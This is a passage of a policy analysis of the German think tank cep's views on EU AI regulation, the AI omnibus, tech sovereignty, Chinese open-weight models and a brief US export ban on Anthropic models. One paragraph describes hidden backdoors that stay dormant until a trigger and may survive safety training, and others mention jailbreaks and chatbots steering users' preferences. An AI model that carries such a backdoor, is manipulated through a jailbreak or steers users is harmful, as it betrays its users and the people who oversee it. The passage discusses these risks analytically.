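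Küsters builds this into a "theory of harm", the account of damage an authority needs before it can act. A popular chatbot collects more data, which its owner uses to improve it and attract more users. The owner also learns what persuades each user and can steer their preferences. Authorities may overlook this because they measure prices and market shares, and a company with a small share of advertising might still control the moment when people make up their minds. In the end a private company sets rules for public debate that nobody voted on, so the ordoliberal worry about private power extends from markets to opinions.

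The evidence for the separate parts is reasonably good. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than humans paid to persuade, whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one. In experiments with 2,582 participants, biased writing suggestions shifted people's attitudes, and warning them about the bias did not help. Testers traced 56 of 450 chatbot answers to false stories from a Moscow-based network. On money, Küsters cites a leaked presentation in which OpenAI apparently offered publishers "priority placement".

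None of this shows a dominant company using a chatbot to sell products and sway voters at the same time. The experiments measure how models can influence study participants, and the Russian case concerns outsiders who feed false stories to models, regardless of the owner's wishes. Küsters himself notes that models are becoming interchangeable, which makes it easier to leave a biased one if users notice the bias. His theory describes a danger that an authority should watch for, but the authority could hardly win a case on this evidence.

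Some of Küsters's remedies are conventional. He wants stricter merger control and a change to the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law that imposes duties in advance on very large platforms. The change would allow the DMA to cover a company because of its AI model as well. He would also like authorities to measure diversity of opinion as well as prices. The Dutch competition authority came close to this in June 2025, when it approved the publisher DPG Media's takeover of the broadcaster RTL Nederland only on condition that independent foundations protect the newsrooms and that news sites remain free to read. Küsters welcomes the decision but doubts that competition officials have the expertise for such judgements.

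Küsters's boldest remedy is "utility engineering", in which researchers put thousands of moral and political dilemmas to a model, work out its preferences from the answers and retrain it towards a chosen set of values. He would let assemblies of citizens drawn by lot choose those values. This would make the choice public, but if one assembly sets the values for every large model, people lose the variety that competing models might offer. An ordoliberal who wants to disperse power should probably prefer several models with different, openly declared leanings.

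### Software, chips and buying European

In November 2024 cep was sceptical of spending heavily on hardware. Küsters wrote a chapter for *Europe's Path to Competitiveness in the Global AI Race* (Küsters, Weil and Carugati, 2024), a study commissioned by the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to Germany's liberal party. He compared Europe with the United States and China and found it behind in large models, computing power, and the patents and AI jobs of leading companies. Between 2019 and 2023, venture capitalists put $314 billion into American AI companies, $136 billion into Chinese ones and $71 billion into those in the EU.

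Küsters concluded that Europe should pay for research, skills and open-source software rather than try to match this spending on chips and data centres. He also wanted it to look for methods that need less computing power, such as small language models and training spread over several sites. He opposed French and German ideas for merging companies into national champions, arguing that this would only create new bottlenecks. But the multi-site training he cited as cost-efficient had reached only 1.3 billion parameters, a tiny number compared with leading models. In the next chapter, Pauline Weil, an independent economist, argued that the EU should attract investment in computing power. Küsters and Kullas's 2026 findings support her view more than his earlier one.

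The Commission presented its Tech Sovereignty Package in June 2026. In *EU Tech Sovereignty Package*, Küsters, Eckhardt and Kullas called it the most coherent attempt so far to reduce Europe's technological dependence, with good ideas and serious risks "in roughly equal measure". They liked the plan to fund the maintenance of open-source software, which institutions can build on without being locked in to a supplier. But the funding of €2 billion over seven years seemed small to them for a strategy meant to replace €264 billion of annual spending on proprietary IT, which is about a thousand times as much per year.

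cep was much warier of the package's cloud law, under which public bodies would classify their systems by how much sovereignty they need and buy accordingly. It would favour European suppliers only in narrowly defined areas of security. Elsewhere, it wanted public bodies to choose suppliers based on price and the freedom to switch, because a general preference for European suppliers would make public purchasing more expensive and protect weak companies. It also wanted the legislature to set any sovereignty requirements, since an earlier attempt to settle such questions through technical certification had stalled for years.

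They cited two decades of falling cloud prices and most European firms' use of several providers as evidence that sweeping preferences are unnecessary. Five months earlier, Küsters and Kullas had named computing power, including the cloud, as the layer that most urgently needed competition policy. These positions are compatible if the remedy for concentration is antitrust enforcement, which is the more ordoliberal choice. But the paper opposing procurement preferences describes a considerably healthier cloud market than the paper calling for faster enforcement does.

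The same text then calls for "binding preferences for EU-origin hardware where it exists and competes on quality". The authors argue that nobody will invest in new European chip factories without guaranteed customers. This conflicts with their warning in the next paragraph that procurement preferences produce "protected industries, not competitive ones". The condition about quality doesn't remove the conflict, because a European chip that is as good and as cheap as its rivals needs no preference. A binding preference matters only when the buyer would otherwise have chosen a foreign chip.

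cep could defend the exception on grounds of security. A data centre that buys an American or Asian chip takes no account of what Europe would suffer if deliveries stopped, and the state may correct such harm to others. But this would justify a preference for a few critical uses, as cep wants for the cloud, or a limited subsidy whose cost everyone can see. It would hardly justify a general rule for the large AI data centres that the EU plans. cep has moved some way from its position of 2024, and it gives the geopolitical situation as the reason.

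### Chinese models and the American cut-off

Judging suppliers by origin raises a harder problem with open-weight models, because many of the best are Chinese. *The Economist* had advised Europe to use them, arguing that they were almost as good as American models, much cheaper, and a fallback if the United States ever cut Europe off. In *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models*, Küsters considers this dangerous. Developers can hide a backdoor in a model, a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears, perhaps during a crisis over Taiwan. Safety training may fail to remove it. He also cites research in which DeepSeek's model censored 85% of politically sensitive topics and repeated more Chinese propaganda than ChatGPT did.

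Those who favour Chinese models can fairly reply that research has shown backdoors are possible, not that DeepSeek or anyone else has installed one, and that an American model could contain one too. A company that runs open weights on its own servers sends no data to China, and nobody in Beijing can switch the model off. Some of the censorship also comes from outside the weights. In *The Algorithmic Hand*, Küsters himself reports that DeepSeek's R1 gave a nuanced answer about Taiwan when it ran on a laptop and a vaguer one through the company's official app. Censored answers about Taiwan matter little to a manufacturer that uses the model to sort repair reports, but an electricity grid operator has good reason to worry about a backdoor.

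Küsters maintains that Europe doesn't need Chinese models because its own, such as those of the French company Mistral, are adequate for most industrial uses. In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models overall are still Chinese. But a factory may not need the strongest general model, and Küsters is probably right that a small model trained for one task can beat a large general one. The same is true of a small Chinese model, however. A European firm would then choose Mistral because it trusts it more, and may have to accept a weaker model for demanding work. Excluding Chinese suppliers would also remove some of the competition that cep welcomed in January 2026, when it cited DeepSeek as one reason no single company had won.

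On 12 June 2026, a few days after the Commission presented its package, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to filter users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The official reasons for the order were the models' growing cybersecurity capabilities and the danger of jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

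In *US Access Ban on Anthropic's Fable/Mythos 5*, Küsters found the justification for the ban flimsy. He argued that every leading model can be jailbroken to some extent, so a government that punishes only one company for this is using the rule as a political tool. He did mention a press report, based on one anonymous source, that a group linked to the Chinese government had gained access to Mythos 5, which would have been a better reason. His main fear was that European companies would now turn to Chinese models, and he called for competitive European ones, including the publicly funded OpenEuroLLM.

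He also thought Washington might soon reverse the order, and it did. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Anthropic had meanwhile worked with the regulators and added a classifier, a filter that blocks attempts to exploit the models (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*). This suggests officials had at least some real security concern, though it doesn't explain why they singled out Anthropic.

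The order lasted 18 days, but it strengthened *The Economist*'s case for insurance. A European company that depended on Fable 5 lost access overnight, while one running an open-weight model on its own servers could carry on, whether the model was French or Chinese. New European models will take years to build, and cep's rule for the cloud is a sensible compromise until then. It would keep suppliers that Europe can't trust out of sensitive systems and let everyone else choose by quality and price.

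## 2025–2026: simplifying the AI rules, and how other think tanks differ

While cep's researchers argued about European chips and Chinese models, the EU was revising the AI Act before its main duties applied. The Commission proposed the changes, known as the AI omnibus, on 19 November 2025. Parliament approved them by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act*. The omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start.

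### What the AI omnibus changed

The EU postponed these duties mainly because the technical standards were late. A standard turns a vague duty, such as "appropriate" accuracy, into steps a company can follow, and the law presumes that a company following the standard complies. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish by April 2025 and then by August 2025, and they missed both deadlines. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliamentary Research Service keeps up to date.

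High-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as hiring software, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices. The Commission had wanted the duties to start some months after it confirmed that standards were ready, and no later than these dates. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. Companies can therefore plan ahead, but they may still have to comply before the standards are ready.

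Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has banned AI that produces realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent, and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Nobody may sell a system intended for either purpose. A company also may not sell a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and it has not taken reasonable precautions. Businesses that use AI break the law only if they produce the material on purpose. cep's 2021 objection to rules for a single technology is weak here, because AI makes this abuse possible on a large scale.

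Several smaller changes ease the Act's requirements. AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure could endanger people or property. Machinery makers follow their sector's safety law instead of two overlapping sets of rules. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but they must support them in learning about it. The Commission also wanted to drop the registration requirement for systems whose use is listed as sensitive but which their providers judge harmless, but Parliament and the member states kept a simplified registration.

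The omnibus also gives the Commission's AI Office more to supervise, including AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group. National authorities remain responsible for the AI that courts, police, border guards and financial institutions use, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS.

The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels has only gained time. This is fair for hiring software, whose makers will face largely the same duties in 2027 as they would have in 2026, but machinery makers have received a more lasting benefit.

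### Contradictory laws as the main burden

The Commission's next step is the Digital Fitness Check, its review of how the EU's digital laws work together. cep contributed *A Comment on the EU Digital Fitness Check* (Küsters, Eckhardt and Vöpel, 2026). The paper takes no position on postponing the high-risk duties but criticises a companion omnibus on data and cybersecurity, which would let companies report security incidents through a single portal without changing the reporting duties themselves. The member states agreed their position on that proposal in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

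The EU has adopted more than a dozen major digital laws since 2020. Küsters and colleagues argue that the number of rules is a poor measure of the burden, although a common response is to count obligations or remove an old rule for every new one. They attribute the burden to unclear definitions, conflicting duties and concepts borrowed from other areas of law. A company can budget for ten clear duties, but if two duties conflict, it risks breaking one law by obeying the other. They add that lawmakers rarely acknowledge the trade-offs between aims such as competitiveness and legal predictability, drawing on *Coping With the Digital Trilemma?*, an article that Küsters and Cecilia Emma Sottilotta published in October 2025.

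The Commission's own figures give only limited support to this diagnosis. Niestadt's (2026) briefing for the European Parliament, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, reports that the Commission expected its AI omnibus to save up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would come from relaxing the duty to train staff, whether or not that duty conflicted with any other law. Contradictions between laws may still be expensive, since the cost of legal uncertainty is much harder to estimate than the cost of a training course.

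cep wants the Commission to look for the contradictions by using generative AI to read the EU's digital laws together, in all languages, and flag terms that mean different things in different laws. The Commission would do the same for each new proposal. A trial would cost little, and lawyers could check the results. But some of the contradictions a language model can find are political compromises between governments that wanted different things, and only lawmakers can resolve those.

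Küsters and colleagues also warn against merging many laws into one, because this encourages lawmakers to trade concessions and makes it harder to amend a single provision later without reopening the rest. The AI omnibus shows how easily a reopened law grows. The Commission proposed it to ease the burden on companies, and Parliament and the member states added two bans. These bans, however, protect people from serious abuse.

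### When openness weakens security

cep's main example of a conflict concerns the DMA, which obliges the largest platforms, called gatekeepers, to open some of their technical interfaces to other companies. Suppose a phone maker has to let a rival's smartwatch display incoming messages. Customers can then buy the rival's watch without changing their phone, which is the sort of competition the lawmakers wanted. But private messages now reach a device from another company, which may protect them less well, and attackers have another way in. The phone maker also has duties under the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law that requires companies to design digital products securely from the start.

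cep still supports the aims of the DMA. It wants regulators to weigh competition against security openly, before they enforce the law, so that platforms and officials don't settle the matter out of public view. Küsters and colleagues say such conflicts have already arisen in specific proceedings, but they don't name any. They also overstate the gap in the law, because the DMA allows a gatekeeper to take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of its operating system. Someone still has to judge what is necessary, and the gatekeeper has a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger, since a closed interface keeps out rivals.

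In other areas, cep doubts that companies should have to share data at all. The Data Act requires makers of connected products to share the data those products generate, and a proposed regulation would create similar duties in finance. cep sees no evidence of a widespread market failure that would justify the Data Act, and thinks voluntary schemes may work better in both areas.

Eucken's principle of open markets suggests an objection to relying on voluntary data sharing. If only the manufacturer of a tractor can read its fault data, the manufacturer can keep independent repair shops out of the market and has little reason to share the data. An ordoliberal would want to know in which markets manufacturers have such power. cep can fairly criticize the Data Act for imposing duties on all industries without that evidence, but this supports narrower duties at least as much as voluntary sharing.

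### Who pays for an AI agent's mistake?

cep also returned to liability, this time because of AI agents, which carry out tasks without a person directing each step. Suppose a travel agency's AI agent books the wrong flights for a hundred customers. The agency chose the agent, a software company built it, and a third company trained the underlying model. Küsters and colleagues point out that the AI Act does not fully settle who is responsible along such a chain, and that lawmakers did not write it with autonomous agents in mind.

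cep invokes Eucken's liability principle. But all three companies gain from the agent, each made some of the decisions, and no person decided to book those flights. The principle rules out letting all three escape liability, but it does not determine how to divide the losses among them, and cep proposes no formula. The customers could probably sue the agency under their contracts. It is less clear whether the agency could recover its losses from much larger suppliers whose terms may exclude liability. The EU's new product liability law would not help with such purely financial losses.

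### Compliance as an opportunity

A year before the comment, cep was more optimistic about the AI Act's effect on small firms. In *SMEs Worldwide Must Prepare Now for Europe's New Ambitious AI Regulation*, Küsters (2025) argued that these firms could turn compliance into a competitive advantage. A firm that checks its training data for bias, as the Act requires, should have more accurate systems and a better reputation. It could keep the cost down by cooperating with others and using EU funding.

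In 2021 cep feared that the law would keep small firms out of AI. The Act could deter some founders and still reward those who persist. But a duty that binds every competitor gives a firm an advantage only over those that comply badly, and if collecting better data were profitable, firms would do it without a law.

Küsters's argument is stronger if customers cannot judge quality for themselves, because an unknown firm could then use its compliance to show that its product is as good as a famous company's. This would work best if an outsider had checked the product, as cep demanded in 2021. Because of the omnibus, a firm that took the advice and got its hiring software ready for August 2026 has paid for compliance earlier than it had to, while its rivals have another 16 months to comply.

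### Five other views

Free-market think tanks are the closest to cep in outlook. *Digital Revival?* (2025), edited by Stagnaro and Năsulea, is a report on EU digital law for one of their networks, EPICENTER. Meyers's *Implementing the AI Act* (2024), from the Centre for European Reform, examines whether the law meets the standards of good regulation. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (2025), by Hacker, Kilian and Costas for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a large German foundation, collects the views of companies and civil society groups. Csernatoni's *The EU’s AI Power Play* (2025), written for Carnegie Europe, opposes the turn towards deregulation. The sharpest contrast with cep comes from the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), which rejects the AI omnibus altogether in its *Response to the Call for Evidence for the Digital Fitness Check* (2026).

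| | Is the Act too heavy? | Delay or cut duties? | Fundamental rights | Who should enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Küsters and colleagues, cep | The main burden is conflict between laws | No stated view on the delay; some data-sharing should be voluntary | Data protection is one aim among several | A new independent EU authority |
| Stagnaro and Năsulea, EPICENTER | Yes, especially for small firms | Clearer definitions and regular updates | Privacy has to be weighed against the benefits of using data | An independent unit for platform law |
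| Meyers, Centre for European Reform | Sensible duties, confusing supervision | Better guidance | Hardly discussed | One authority per country, or fast coordination |
| Hacker and colleagues, Bertelsmann Stiftung | Good aims, difficult in practice | Adjust deadlines and remove duplication | A limit on simplification | Unified oversight |
| Csernatoni, Carnegie Europe | No, other barriers matter more | Against deregulation | Essential, alongside industrial policy | More uniform enforcement across countries |
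| Civil Liberties Union for Europe | No, enforcement is too weak | Neither | A binding limit | Existing authorities with more resources |

cep and EPICENTER both object to vague terms, which hurt small firms most because they can't afford lawyers to interpret them. Meyers defends some of this vagueness. If the law demands "appropriate" accuracy, the requirement can rise as the technology improves, whereas a fixed number would soon be too low or might be impossible to reach. Companies and regulators can work out the details in standards. In December 2024 he called the April 2025 deadline for those standards unrealistic, and he was right. But his defence of broad duties depends on the standards, and without them a small firm is left with the vague duty alone.

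Csernatoni blames Europe's weakness in AI less on regulation than on the shortage of venture capital, a fragmented market and dependence on foreign cloud companies, three of which have nearly 70% of the European market. Meyers cites a survey in which American firms were more likely than European ones to call business regulation a barrier to investment. Even the EPICENTER report gives priority to Europe's shortage of long-term savings.

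These are good reasons to doubt that deregulation alone would produce European AI leaders, but they don't show that the rules are harmless. Strict rules may be one reason investors stay away, and a survey of existing firms leaves out those that were never founded. Csernatoni concedes that Europe's reputation for strict rules deters founders and investors. She wants the EU to foster AI champions, a policy Küsters has opposed.

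### How much does compliance cost?

Nobody in this debate has good figures. The Commission first put the maximum compliance cost for companies at €10,000, but later said that several of its estimates may have been too low. Niestadt reports that the Commission carried out no separate impact assessment for the AI omnibus because it regarded the changes as technical. The savings it predicted amount to about one euro a year for each person in the EU. That estimate is for the Commission's own proposal, before Parliament and the member states restored the registration duty and part of the training duty.

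Hacker and colleagues conducted 15 interviews and held a workshop with 15 participants in September and October 2025. Companies generally supported the risk-based approach but struggled to classify their systems and to work out who was responsible for what. Some interviewees described firms that avoid high-risk products or knowingly risk not complying. Participants also mentioned compliance as a competitive advantage, which gives Küsters some support. The researchers chose participants for their variety, so the study can show what kinds of problems exist but not how common or expensive they are. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the work.

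Even without these figures, there is a case for postponing the high-risk duties, because without standards, companies would have had to guess in August 2026 what the law required of them. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe objects that a delay postpones fixing weak enforcement, gives people less protection and upsets the plans of companies that had prepared in time. Ordoliberals should take the last point seriously, since Eucken wanted rules to change rarely. The delay was probably justified on balance, but it leaves job applicants less protected, because the makers of hiring software can put off checking it for bias.

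### Rights and competitiveness

The Civil Liberties Union for Europe argues that fundamental rights are not "red tape". The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds lawmakers, who can't set it aside just because a rule is expensive. The group is right, but that doesn't settle how a law should protect those rights. The Charter doesn't specify which form a provider must fill in or when the high-risk duties should start. It also protects the freedom to conduct a business, and lawmakers may restrict rights if the restriction is proportionate.

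cep had based its stricter demands of 2021 on the Charter, but the 2026 comment does not mention it and treats data protection as one of several aims that regulators have to reconcile. This may only reflect the difference between a long legal analysis and a short comment.

### An independent enforcer

cep's most ambitious proposal is a European Digital Enforcement Authority, independent of the Commission. It would start with the DMA and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on illegal content and other risks on online platforms, and could later coordinate with the authorities that enforce the AI Act. At present the Commission is the sole enforcer of the DMA, but it also conducts the EU's trade and industrial policy. If it fines an American platform, Washington can dismiss the fine as a bargaining move in a trade dispute. If it holds back, European rivals can suspect a deal. Stagnaro and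 Năsulea had suggested a similar body a year earlier for much the same reason, and Eucken's independent monopoly office is an obvious precedent.

Küsters and colleagues also object that the AI Act divides supervision between the Commission and the member states, many of which had not named their authorities by the August 2025 deadline. Meyers had warned that this would lead to disputes over jurisdiction and conflicting decisions. He suggested more modest remedies, such as each country putting one authority in charge, as Spain planned to do, or the EU creating a quick way to resolve conflicts.

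The Civil Liberties Union for Europe would give the existing authorities more money and better coordination. It cites a figure from the privacy group noyb that only about 1.3% of cases before national data protection authorities end in a fine. That is weak evidence of lax enforcement, because some complaints are unfounded and some companies correct the problem without being fined. But a new authority would also need staff and money.

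The omnibus has somewhat reduced the division by giving the AI Office more work. Because the AI Office is part of the Commission, this also makes the conflict of interest that worries cep more important.

cep takes the European Central Bank as its model. But the EU treaties guarantee the bank's independence and give it one overriding goal, stable prices. A digital authority would have to choose between competition and security in cases like that of the smartwatch, and cep itself wants "explicit political guidance" for such choices. Lawmakers would therefore have to set the priorities before the authority could apply them independently. EU case law also limits how much discretion the Commission can hand over to an agency that the treaties don't provide for. An authority as independent as the central bank might need a treaty change, which every member state would have to ratify.
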